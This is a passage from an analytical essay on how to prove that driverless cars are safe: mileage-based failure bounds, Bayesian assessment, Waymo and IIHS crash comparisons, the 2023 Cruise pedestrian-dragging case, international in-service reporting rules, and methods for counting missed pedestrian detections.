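After a million miles without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below three failures per million miles. Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. The formula is the one behind the ISO 21448 validation target, used here to calculate a limit on the failure rate from the distance driven.

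The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, which calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

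That is the easy case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths involving the fleet. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They conclude that developers could not show their cars were safe by test driving them before release. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to support a claim about them.

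Ten years later, Waymo has almost covered the RAND distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, but its record includes deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists a collision of at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo in San Francisco, a motorcyclist in Arizona who hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road, and a pedestrian killed in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

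The Dallas crash falls outside the period and the cities that Waymo's total covers. If the other two crashes count, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper limit is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate in the RAND report. If neither counts, the limit is 1.1, almost exactly the human rate. Counting both is too harsh, because the RAND figure counts each death once, while a crash of six vehicles would appear in the record of all six. Counting neither lets somebody remove crashes after deciding who caused them, whereas a human benchmark includes blameless drivers too. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes on their own, which seems right whether or not the two crashes count.

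Developers could also count disengagements, the occasions on which a person behind the wheel takes over from the software, because they are more frequent than crashes. Many observers followed the disengagement rate when most self-driving cars still had a person behind the wheel. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against treating a falling rate as proof of safety. As the software improves, its supervisors may trust it more and pay less attention, so the rate may fall because they fail to take over when they should.

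### Starting from a belief and assuming the worst

The 3/n bound is the same whether or not engineers have good reason to expect the fleet to be safe. Bayesian statistics can take such reasons into account. An assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But when failures are rare, the data change this distribution only slowly, so an assessor who chooses a prior for convenience can build the conclusion into it without noticing.

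The 2019 paper's answer is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed further. The assessor doesn't have to supply a whole curve, only two statements:

1. With probability $\theta$, the true failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$.
2. The rate cannot be lower than some tiny value, such as $10^{-15}$ per mile, because a tyre can always burst.

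Infinitely many priors satisfy both statements. The method searches them for the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the miles have been driven. If there has been no failure, this worst prior has only two points. It puts the whole probability $\theta$ at the goal itself, so that a good fleet is only just good enough. It puts the rest immediately above the rate $p$ that the assessor wants to rule out, because a fleet that is only slightly too dangerous has the best chance of a clean record. The confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is then

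$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

In Zhao and colleagues' example, $p$ is the human fatality rate from the RAND report, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure that the fleet meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. This takes 69 million miles without a death, because a fleet at the goal would cover that distance without a death about 99% of the time, and a fleet at the human rate about 47% of the time. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, considerably more than the RAND figure.

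The conclusion in the first case depends mostly on the assessor's 90% confidence before the cars set out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety channel, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. The verified obstacle detector described earlier has this architecture, and the argument is reasonable for a car that has one. It seems much harder to justify being 90% sure that a neural network makes a car a hundred times safer than a human driver. The assessor has to state that belief openly, but the method can't check whether it is true.

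By the same theorem, a single death raises the mileage the optimistic assessor needs, to be 95% sure that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, from 69 million to roughly 1.6 billion miles. This is because the worst prior now makes good fleets almost perfect, with a rate near $10^{-15}$, so a death is very hard to explain unless the fleet is bad. For a stricter claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement after one death at 3.9 billion miles. Most assessors may find this too pessimistic, but it shows how much a single fatal crash can change a favourable figure.

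The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. An update may change that rate, so a later section covers how far miles driven with old software count as evidence about new software.

### Failures that the log describes badly or leaves out

So far the fleet's record has been accepted without question. Salako and Muhammad, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), examined what happens if it lacks detail. Their example is an onboard safety monitor that either allows the planner's next manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly, with probability $P$ per decision, or by failing to intervene when it should, with probability $Q$. A detailed log records which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse one records only that the monitor was wrong.

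For $n$ decisions with $k_1$ needless interventions and $k_2$ missed ones, the two logs lead to different likelihoods, which are the functions that measure how well each pair of values explains the data:

$$P^{k_1} Q^{k_2} (1-P-Q)^{n-k_1-k_2} \quad \text{and} \quad (P+Q)^{k_1+k_2}(1-P-Q)^{n-k_1-k_2}.$$

Until the first failure, the two expressions are identical and the assessor loses nothing by using the coarse log. After that, they differ. In the example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor errs at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and requires 95% confidence after seeing the data. If the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake, restoring the assessor's confidence takes about 10 billion further correct decisions with the coarse log and about 10 trillion with the detailed log, a thousand times as many.

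Knowing which kind of mistake the monitor made leaves the assessor less confident than knowing only that it made one. If the mistake was a missed intervention, the assessor has to consider that a good monitor might make nearly all of its rare errors by intervening needlessly. In that case, even one missed intervention is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who knows only that there was a mistake doesn't have to consider this. The thousandfold figure assumes that neither kind of failure has a probability below $10^{-15}$. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses an intervention, no number of correct decisions will restore the lost confidence.

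The coarse log therefore makes the monitor look better than the evidence justifies, even though the assessor used a method designed to be pessimistic. For assessors who have only a coarse log, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into kinds and using the lowest. With two unexplained failures, there are three cases to try.

Supplying the missing detail is laborious. If the monitor lets the car proceed, engineers can see from the next few seconds whether that was right. If it brakes, they can't see what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome doesn't prove that the braking was necessary. They have to simulate the alternative, including how the pedestrian might have reacted, and errors in the simulation can make the answer wrong.

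The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert failures per decision into injuries per mile. Their main model treats successive decisions as independent. In a variant that allows for doubt about that independence, confidence first rises with the number of correct decisions but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

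They also leave aside failures that never enter the log, and for missed pedestrians that is the more serious defect. A simple extension of the 3/n bound shows its effect. If the log records each failure with probability $r$, the rate of recorded failures is $rp$, and a clean log supports only

$$p < \frac{3}{rn}.$$

If a log catches only one failure in ten, a million miles without a logged failure are about as much evidence as 100,000 failure-free miles with a log that catches every failure. If the car logs only what its detector reports, the share of failures the log catches, $r$, is close to zero for people the detector never finds. A clean log is then practically no evidence about those failures, however many miles it covers.

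### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

For injuries, $r$ is probably close to 1. A federal order requires companies to report any crash of an automated car in which someone claims to have been hurt, and a company that hides one risks enforcement. The newest comparison of such crashes with human driving is Waymo's own, and it covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

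Waymo's researchers estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. They start with police crash records and mileage for passenger cars in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They then adjust the human crash rate for the districts where Waymo drives most, since a downtown mile is more dangerous than a suburban one. For injuries, they also correct for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police.

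For pedestrians, that number is 93 crashes with injuries. Waymo had 7, about 93% fewer. Chance could have affected such a small count considerably. The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates gives a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 14.4 for a count of 7. If the figure of 93 is exact, that interval corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 97%.

The figure of 93 is also an estimate, and its weakest part may be the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo acknowledges that this correction is a national figure and may not fit individual cities. Without the correction, the expected number would fall to about 63. Seven crashes would still be 89% fewer than that, and even 14.4 would be 77% fewer. The benchmark would have to be wrong by much more for Waymo's cars to be as dangerous to pedestrians as human drivers are.

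The method has been peer-reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, presented an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles. That research was also Waymo's, so a study from outside the company carries extra weight.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes across all companies, and the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police.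 Waymo's cars were driving themselves unsupervised in 64 of those reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Waymo against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Pedestrian injured | 93% lower |
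| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Anyone injured | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Anyone injured | 81% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Any crash a person would report | 68% lower |

The two results for injuries are close, even though the researchers used different periods and methods. For all reportable crashes, IIHS found large differences between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS gave no separate result for pedestrians, so the figure most relevant to pedestrians the car fails to detect still comes only from Waymo's analysis.

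The institute was more critical of the data. Companies must report crashes but not how many miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### What an average can hide

Critics mostly accept that Waymo's cars crash less often, but they dispute what this shows. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works and reveals little about the driving software. The objection matters more to an engineer assessing the perception component than to a city deciding whether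 to admit robotaxis, because old cars and distracted drivers are what the city's pedestrians face now. For the engineer, an attentive driver in a recent car with emergency braking would be a better benchmark, but police records don't identify such drivers.

According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, who contributed to UL 4600, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down odd cases and minor incidents. An average can conceal a specific weakness. Suppose Waymo drives 2% of its miles in rain after dark, and the expected human crashes are spread evenly over the miles. Human drivers would then be expected to have about two crashes that injure pedestrians in those conditions. If Waymo had none, the upper limit on its expected number would be three, about 1.6 times the human figure. The fleet could therefore be more dangerous than human drivers in the rain at night, and its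 overall result would hardly show it.

This problem is worse for conditions the record doesn't cover. According to Quartz (2026), the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Real driving has the great advantage of including events nobody imagined, but only on the streets and in the hours and weather in which the company chose to operate. A manufacturer that prudently withdraws its cars from heavy rain also stops collecting evidence about those conditions.

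The comparison also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police records treat human drivers the same way. If a Waymo car brakes without reason and another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a pedestrian, the comparison excludes that crash.

### Misses without a crash and crashes without a miss

Outcome data describe the whole car in its surroundings, and perception is only one part of that. As with the indicator for late detections, the rate of injuries from missed or late detections is how often they occur multiplied by the share that end in an injury. The fleet's record limits only the product. Seven pedestrian injuries in 271.3 million miles give 95% confidence that the underlying rate is below about one in 21 million miles. If we again use the invented assumption that one late detection in a thousand ends in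 a collision, and count every collision as an injury, the record would be compatible with a late detection every 21,000 miles. If only one in ten thousand ends in a collision, it would be compatible with one every 2,100 miles. The record is equally compatible with no late detections, because all seven people might have stepped out from behind parked vans.

Someone who judges by outcomes can reply that misses which never hurt anyone don't matter, and that is a good reply as long as the second factor, the chance that a miss hurts someone, stays the same. But that chance depends on whether pedestrians step back, other drivers stop or the planner happens to be slowing down anyway. A detector whose misses were harmless for these reasons may be much less safe where people expect cars to yield, and this would show up in the crash count only after people were injured. To separate the two factors,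 engineers have to estimate how often the detector misses, which is difficult without labels.

Waymo's school bus violations show that a crash count can miss dangerous behaviour. Its December 2025 recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), but the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Judged by injuries, each of these trips was a success. The evidence came from the schools, which were looking for something more specific than a crash.

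Many crashes, on the other hand, have nothing to do with perception. Even a perfect detector can't stop another driver from running into the back of a stopped car. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026, and its car was standing still in 82 of them.

The January 2026 collision in Santa Monica is a harder case. It is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injuries in Waymo's comparison, which covers that city and month. By Waymo's account, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6, which would have removed about seven-eighths of the impact's energy. If that is accurate, the crash tally includes a failure that the detector did not contribute to.

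The account depends on a few hundredths of a second. A car braking at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs another 45 centimetres to stop from 6 mph. At 17 mph it covers that distance in 0.06 seconds, about two frames of a camera that takes 30 images a second. If part of the girl was visible two frames before the software registered her, an instant detection might have prevented the collision. This can't be determined from the crash report. Someone would have to go through the sensor recordings and mark the first frame in which she could be seen.

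Examining the detector also wouldn't show whether 17 mph was slow enough beside a row of stopped cars near an elementary school. A careful driver allows for children who are still out of sight. A car that doesn't may have a planning problem even if its perception is faultless.

NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened an investigation of the collision the same month. The Straits Times mentioned the investigation again on 9 November 2026 but reported no result, and Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) described it that month as still under way. Ten months after the crash, the only public account of what the car detected, and when, still came from Waymo.

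## The view that an outside authority must see the results

People who want outside oversight object that a single company collects the evidence, interprets it and decides who may look at it. They can object to this without believing that Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision is false.

In the earlier example of an indicator for late detections, a count of 21 refuted the safety claim, but the company's own reviewers decide which cases to exclude. If they give the detector the benefit of the doubt in eight unclear cases, the count falls to 13 and no longer breaches the limit, even though no one has lied. An outside reviewer who has the same recordings but no service to keep running might judge those eight cases differently.

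An authority can also compare failures across companies, each of which may have seen a particular kind only once or twice. It can suspend a permit or force a recall when the manufacturer would rather wait. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, pointed out that developers already collected such data to improve their systems but had no duty to share them.

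### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

The best-known case for outside access involves Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran robotaxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a downtown street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the car. Cruise published both reports in January 2024.

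According to Exponent, the self-driving car had detected the woman before the Nissan struck her. The self-driving car began to brake only just before it reached her, and hit her at nearly its full speed of about 19 mph. She was underneath it when it stopped. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, so the planner did not take her into account.

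The software that classifies collisions then made a second error when it registered the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay put after others, and this classification made the car pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, but here the car first needed to know that nobody was underneath it.

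The next day, Cruise staff met officials, some of them by video call, from agencies including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff knew about the dragging and meant to rely on the full video to show it. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the end of the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. It received the complete video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

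Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. The firm was working for Cruise, so its criticisms carry more weight than its more lenient conclusion. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. By then it had accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision, and its chief executive had resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

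Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have recurred once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without anyone behind the wheel, so Cruise could hardly have learned of the risk from the fleet's record. But within hours of the crash, Cruise had a video of the whole event.

The case is a stronger argument for access to recordings than for more crash reports. Cruise reported the crash promptly but omitted the most important part, that the car had dragged a pedestrian. If the DMV had been able to retrieve the recording itself, it would not have depended on a video call or on what Cruise's staff chose to mention. It also helped that more than one agency was asking, because the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

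### The manufacturers' case for limits

Carmakers do not oppose oversight in principle, but they argue about how much to report, who may see it and how others will interpret it. OICA, their international association, welcomed the United Nations rules on automated driving in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of documents from the negotiations.

Crash reporting does burden companies, particularly when they have to investigate a minor scrape as quickly as a serious injury. American regulators have partly accepted this. In a March notice, NHTSA (2026) said it had simplified its crash reporting rules to reduce the burden and focus on information critical to safety.

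Confidentiality complicates the case for outside review. In 2022 Waymo won a lawsuit to stop the California DMV from releasing parts of the company's permit application, which it argued contained trade secrets. A company has a fair claim to protect its source code or the details of its maps, but a much weaker claim to protect the record of when a car detected someone it then hit. A regulator can also examine a recording without publishing it, so the need to keep information from competitors doesn't justify withholding it from the regulator.

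The best argument for limits is that crash figures mislead people who lack context. When NHTSA (2022) first summarised its reports, they covered 130 crashes from 25 companies. It warned that it had sorted crashes by the vehicle's equipment, even if that equipment was switched off. It also warned that some companies had confused driver assistance with automated driving, and that a single crash could appear in several reports. Four years later, IIHS still had to remove hundreds of duplicates.

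Small fleets add another difficulty. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from TRL, the British transport research company where Perren works, argues that their event rates can't be compared with those of ordinary traffic until analysts allow for differences in exposure to risk. That is true, and it is a reason to report mileage and driving conditions along with the crashes, because a company that withholds its mileage can't fairly complain that outsiders are judging its crashes without context.

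### Two UN texts with the same requirements

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. They have the same technical requirements but fall under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

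Neither text binds manufacturers yet. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was about a month away. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a later date for Regulation No. 185. Members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it is adopted and enters into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest.

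The global regulation has been in the UN's registry since the vote, but it has no effect in a country until that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members are expected to start that process, and to notify the forum in writing if they conclude they can't adopt the rules. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt them, though the rules may still influence what American regulators consider good evidence.

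Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main duties in the draft. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which governs how it handles safety from development until after deployment, and submit to regular internal and external audits. It must also present a safety case for the automated driving system. After deployment, it must carry out in-service monitoring and reporting, which means monitoring its vehicles, investigating safety-relevant occurrences and reporting them to the authorities, and using what it learns to revise its hazard analysis.

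Each vehicle must also have a data storage system that records safety-related information and protects it from manipulation. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface, in a standard format, with the manufacturer's explanation of how to read them. Such an interface would have been useful to the DMV in October 2023 if it had given access to the camera recording, which showed the legs of the woman under the Cruise car. The software was not tracking her, so the object list alone would have omitted her.

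The draft rules contain almost no numbers. They require a car to "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter to its driving, but they set no permissible miss rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records an explanation from the Japanese delegate, a co-chair of the drafting group, that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. An authority will therefore judge each manufacturer largely by thresholds that the manufacturer proposed. The ISO standards have the same weakness, but under the draft rules somebody outside the company has the power to question the thresholds.

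### Does a miss count if nobody is hurt?

Both texts have an annex listing reportable occurrences and the type of report each requires. Collisions are reportable as "critical occurrences". Failures to meet the driving requirements are a separate category, and the negotiators have been trying to clarify its threshold.

A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would remove collisions from the examples of such failures, on the grounds that other people cause some collisions and no car could avoid others, such as when someone suddenly appears in front of it. Manufacturers would still have to report collisions as critical occurrences. This distinction makes sense, because the company would have to report a case like the one in Santa Monica without thereby admitting that the car drove badly.

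A manufacturer can have to report a missed pedestrian even without a crash. Overlooking someone in the car's path seems to breach the requirement to detect and respond. Performance issues that pose an unreasonable risk are also reportable. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would define these as deviations, degradations or limitations that affect the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain. They would also have to stem from events that present an unreasonable risk or go beyond expected variability. Under this definition, a manufacturer would probably have to report a detector that kept overlooking people under umbrellas, but not one that missed a distant pedestrian for half a second.

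The same proposal would delete references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding thresholds for hazard exposure. These references are the parts most like a safety performance indicator, because a manufacturer could use them to decide when to report before anybody was hurt. Without them, reporting would depend more on the manufacturer's own idea of "expected variability". The guidance is still changing, and in May 2026 the drafting group had yet to settle the practical side of in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group has until January 2029 to submit its final amendments for the next phase.

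### The EU, the United States and Britain in late 2026

The EU already has binding rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has since been amended, with a consolidated version dated March 2026. The original version covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on fixed routes between hubs and in automated valet parking. An authority must approve the type of automated driving system, and the manufacturer then reports data from vehicles in use to the type-approval authorities.

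Two of the EU's definitions apply directly to missed pedestrians. The first, "operational safety", largely corresponds to the safety of the intended functionality in ISO 21448, and the regulation lists "false/missed detection" as an example of a threat to it. The second defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This test is more concrete than ISO's, which relies on societal moral concepts, but applying it requires the kind of human benchmark that Waymo and IIHS had to construct. The EU also defines in-service monitoring to include data from sources other than the manufacturer.

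The United States relies on NHTSA's Standing General Order, which covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, where a person must supervise the car. Companies must report a crash that meets specified criteria within five calendar days of learning about it, and must report other crashes involving automated driving systems monthly. The order helps NHTSA find possible defects. For example, the agency's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility began with four crash reports. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for another three years.

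The American order requires companies to report only crashes. It does not require them to report that a pedestrian had to jump out of a robotaxi's way, or that a car drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, as Waymo's cars did before its recall.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. The Act is not yet fully in force. In 2025 the government announced that it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

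A scheme that Perren and colleagues proposed in 2022 shows what British monitoring could look like. They designed it for pods and shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph, but intended it to extend to other vehicles. Before deployment, the manufacturer would agree to a minimum set of measurements and add others to test the claims in its own safety case. The manufacturer would investigate and classify each event of interest. It would immediately report to the regulator any injury collision and any event indicating that its safety case was no longer valid, and would report most other data periodically.

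| Rules | Standing in late 2026 | Reports go to | A missed pedestrian without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period runs to about 30 January 2027 | Authorities | Reportable if it breaches the driving requirements or shows an unreasonable risk |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established, but needs national law | Authorities | As above |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended | Type-approval authorities | Counts as a hazard that the manufacturer must control |
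| US Standing General Order | In use | NHTSA | Not reportable |
| British proposal of 2022 | Act passed, full regime planned for 2027 | In-use regulator | Reportable at once if it invalidates the safety case |

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Critics of crash reporting object that an authority learns about a dangerous car only after it has hit someone. For a small fleet, even that information comes slowly. At the human rate in the RAND report, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet of 50 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would cause about 1.7 injuries a year. A regulator could conclude little from a year without injuries, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have such a year about one time in six.

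A regulator could learn more from events that happen more often. If near-collisions were twenty times as common as injuries, the same fleet would have about 35 a year, and a regulator could notice within months if the rate doubled. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy* makes this argument for recording more than collisions. It proposes seven categories of event, including near-collisions and safety-critical events, adapted from studies of ordinary driving. A data specification from the International Telecommunication Union, ITU (2022), also includes dangerous deterioration in the software's awareness of its surroundings, which is much closer to what an engineer assessing perception wants to know.

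California has taken a step in this direction with the DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025), a form for reporting the time, coordinates and underlying causes of failures that affect a system's driving. Collisions are only one of nine categories of cause, alongside software, hardware and weather. But the form is most useful for failures that somebody has noticed, and a missed pedestrian may not count as a "system failure" if nothing in the car was broken.

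Early signs are also easier to misread than injuries. Suppose two fleets have the same number of near-collisions, but one company's monitor catches half of them and the other's catches a tenth. The company with the better monitor will report five times as many and look more dangerous. If the regulator or the press punishes it for that, other companies will learn to monitor less closely. A regulator would need to know how each company finds its events, and to check a sample of ordinary trips for events the company missed.

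Perren and colleagues' rule about the safety case avoids part of this problem because it ties the report to a claim that the manufacturer made before launch, so it doesn't require comparable event rates from different companies. In the example of late detections, the company would have to tell the regulator after the 21st case in ten days that the claim had failed, even though no one had been hurt. The rule would combine the standards' view with outside oversight, and it may be the most practical way to report early signs. It works only if the regulator has approved the threshold in advance and can inspect the cases that the company excluded.

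No such rule can make a company report a miss it doesn't know about. Perren and colleagues recognise that vehicles can capture only some events, and propose additional ways to detect them. Cameras on school buses have already detected events involving Waymo's cars in Austin. For pedestrians, the equivalent might be a complaint from someone who had to jump back. The regulator could check the complaint against the car's recording if the company had kept it.

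### Continuous assessment is still on paper

CERTAIN, an EU-funded research project, is trying to build a working system for in-service monitoring. It starts from the periodic technical inspection, the regular roadworthiness test for cars in Europe. An inspector can measure whether the brakes grip evenly, but the test was not designed to show whether a software update or a worn sensor has made the car worse at detecting people. The project wants to supplement inspections with data collected from vehicles in operation throughout their lives.

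By April 2026, CERTAIN had specified what a monitoring and reporting system should do, drawing on advice from manufacturers and approval authorities and on earlier EU projects. A report on how to govern the system and connect it with inspections was still in preparation. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". So although European authorities have a legal right to field data, they do not yet have an established method for using those data to judge whether a car still detects pedestrians well enough.

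## Can missed pedestrians be counted when nobody has labelled them?

A manufacturer can look up how many pedestrians its cars detected last month, but not how many they missed, because the log contains only what the cars reported. All five views eventually require a count of missed pedestrians. A threshold for missed detections is useless without one, and an engineer who relies on redundant sensors has to know how often all of them miss the same person. The views differ on what kind of count is good enough. An engineer who trusts redundancy may accept a number that software infers from disagreements between sensors, while a regulator deciding whether to suspend a permit has more reason to want people to review the recordings.

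### Ways to find a miss afterwards

To find misses in a recording, engineers need something to compare the object list with. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes between ground truth, which describes the world perfectly, and a reference, which only has to be closer to the truth than the system being tested. In practice engineers always work with a reference, and every reference has gaps.

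The least expensive substitute for human labels comes from later frames of the same drive. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, its sensors may already have recorded her at 30. Software can follow her track backwards and count the frames in which she was visible but not detected. This works well for late detections, but it can't find a pedestrian the car never detects. The software also has to work out when the pedestrian became visible, or it may count misses for the time she was hidden behind a van.

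A stronger model can re-label the car's recordings offline. It doesn't have to finish in a fraction of a second, so it can be much larger than the car's network and can examine the frames before and after each moment. Hoss and colleagues say that fully automating this process greatly reduces the effort and can still produce better data than the car's own software, though usually worse data than human checking would. But the offline model has only the car's recordings, so it can't find a person hidden by dirt on the lens. If both networks were trained on similar pictures, they may also miss the same pedestrians, such as people under umbrellas.

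People need no special training to recognise an umbrella, but paying them to label images is expensive. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate that labelling one image takes 5 to 90 minutes and costs roughly €0.80 to €22.50 at German wages. They also estimate that proving directly that a perception component is safer than human drivers, judged by fatal accidents, would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. The labelling alone would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. People can therefore label only a sample, and they too will overlook someone who is barely visible in the recording.

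Disagreements between sensors take almost no effort to collect. If the lidar and radar report a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, software can take a majority vote and count a miss against the camera. Hoss and colleagues think such votes could be extended to billions of kilometres, though in 2021 they knew of no published use on real vehicle data. The vote fails when most of the sensors miss a pedestrian. If only the radar detects her, the software counts a false alarm against the radar.

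| Reference | Misses it can reveal | Misses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Later frames | People detected late | People never detected |
| Stronger offline model | People the smaller network overlooked | People absent from the recording or unfamiliar to both networks |
| Human labels | Most people visible in the sample | People hidden from the sensors, and rare cases outside the sample |
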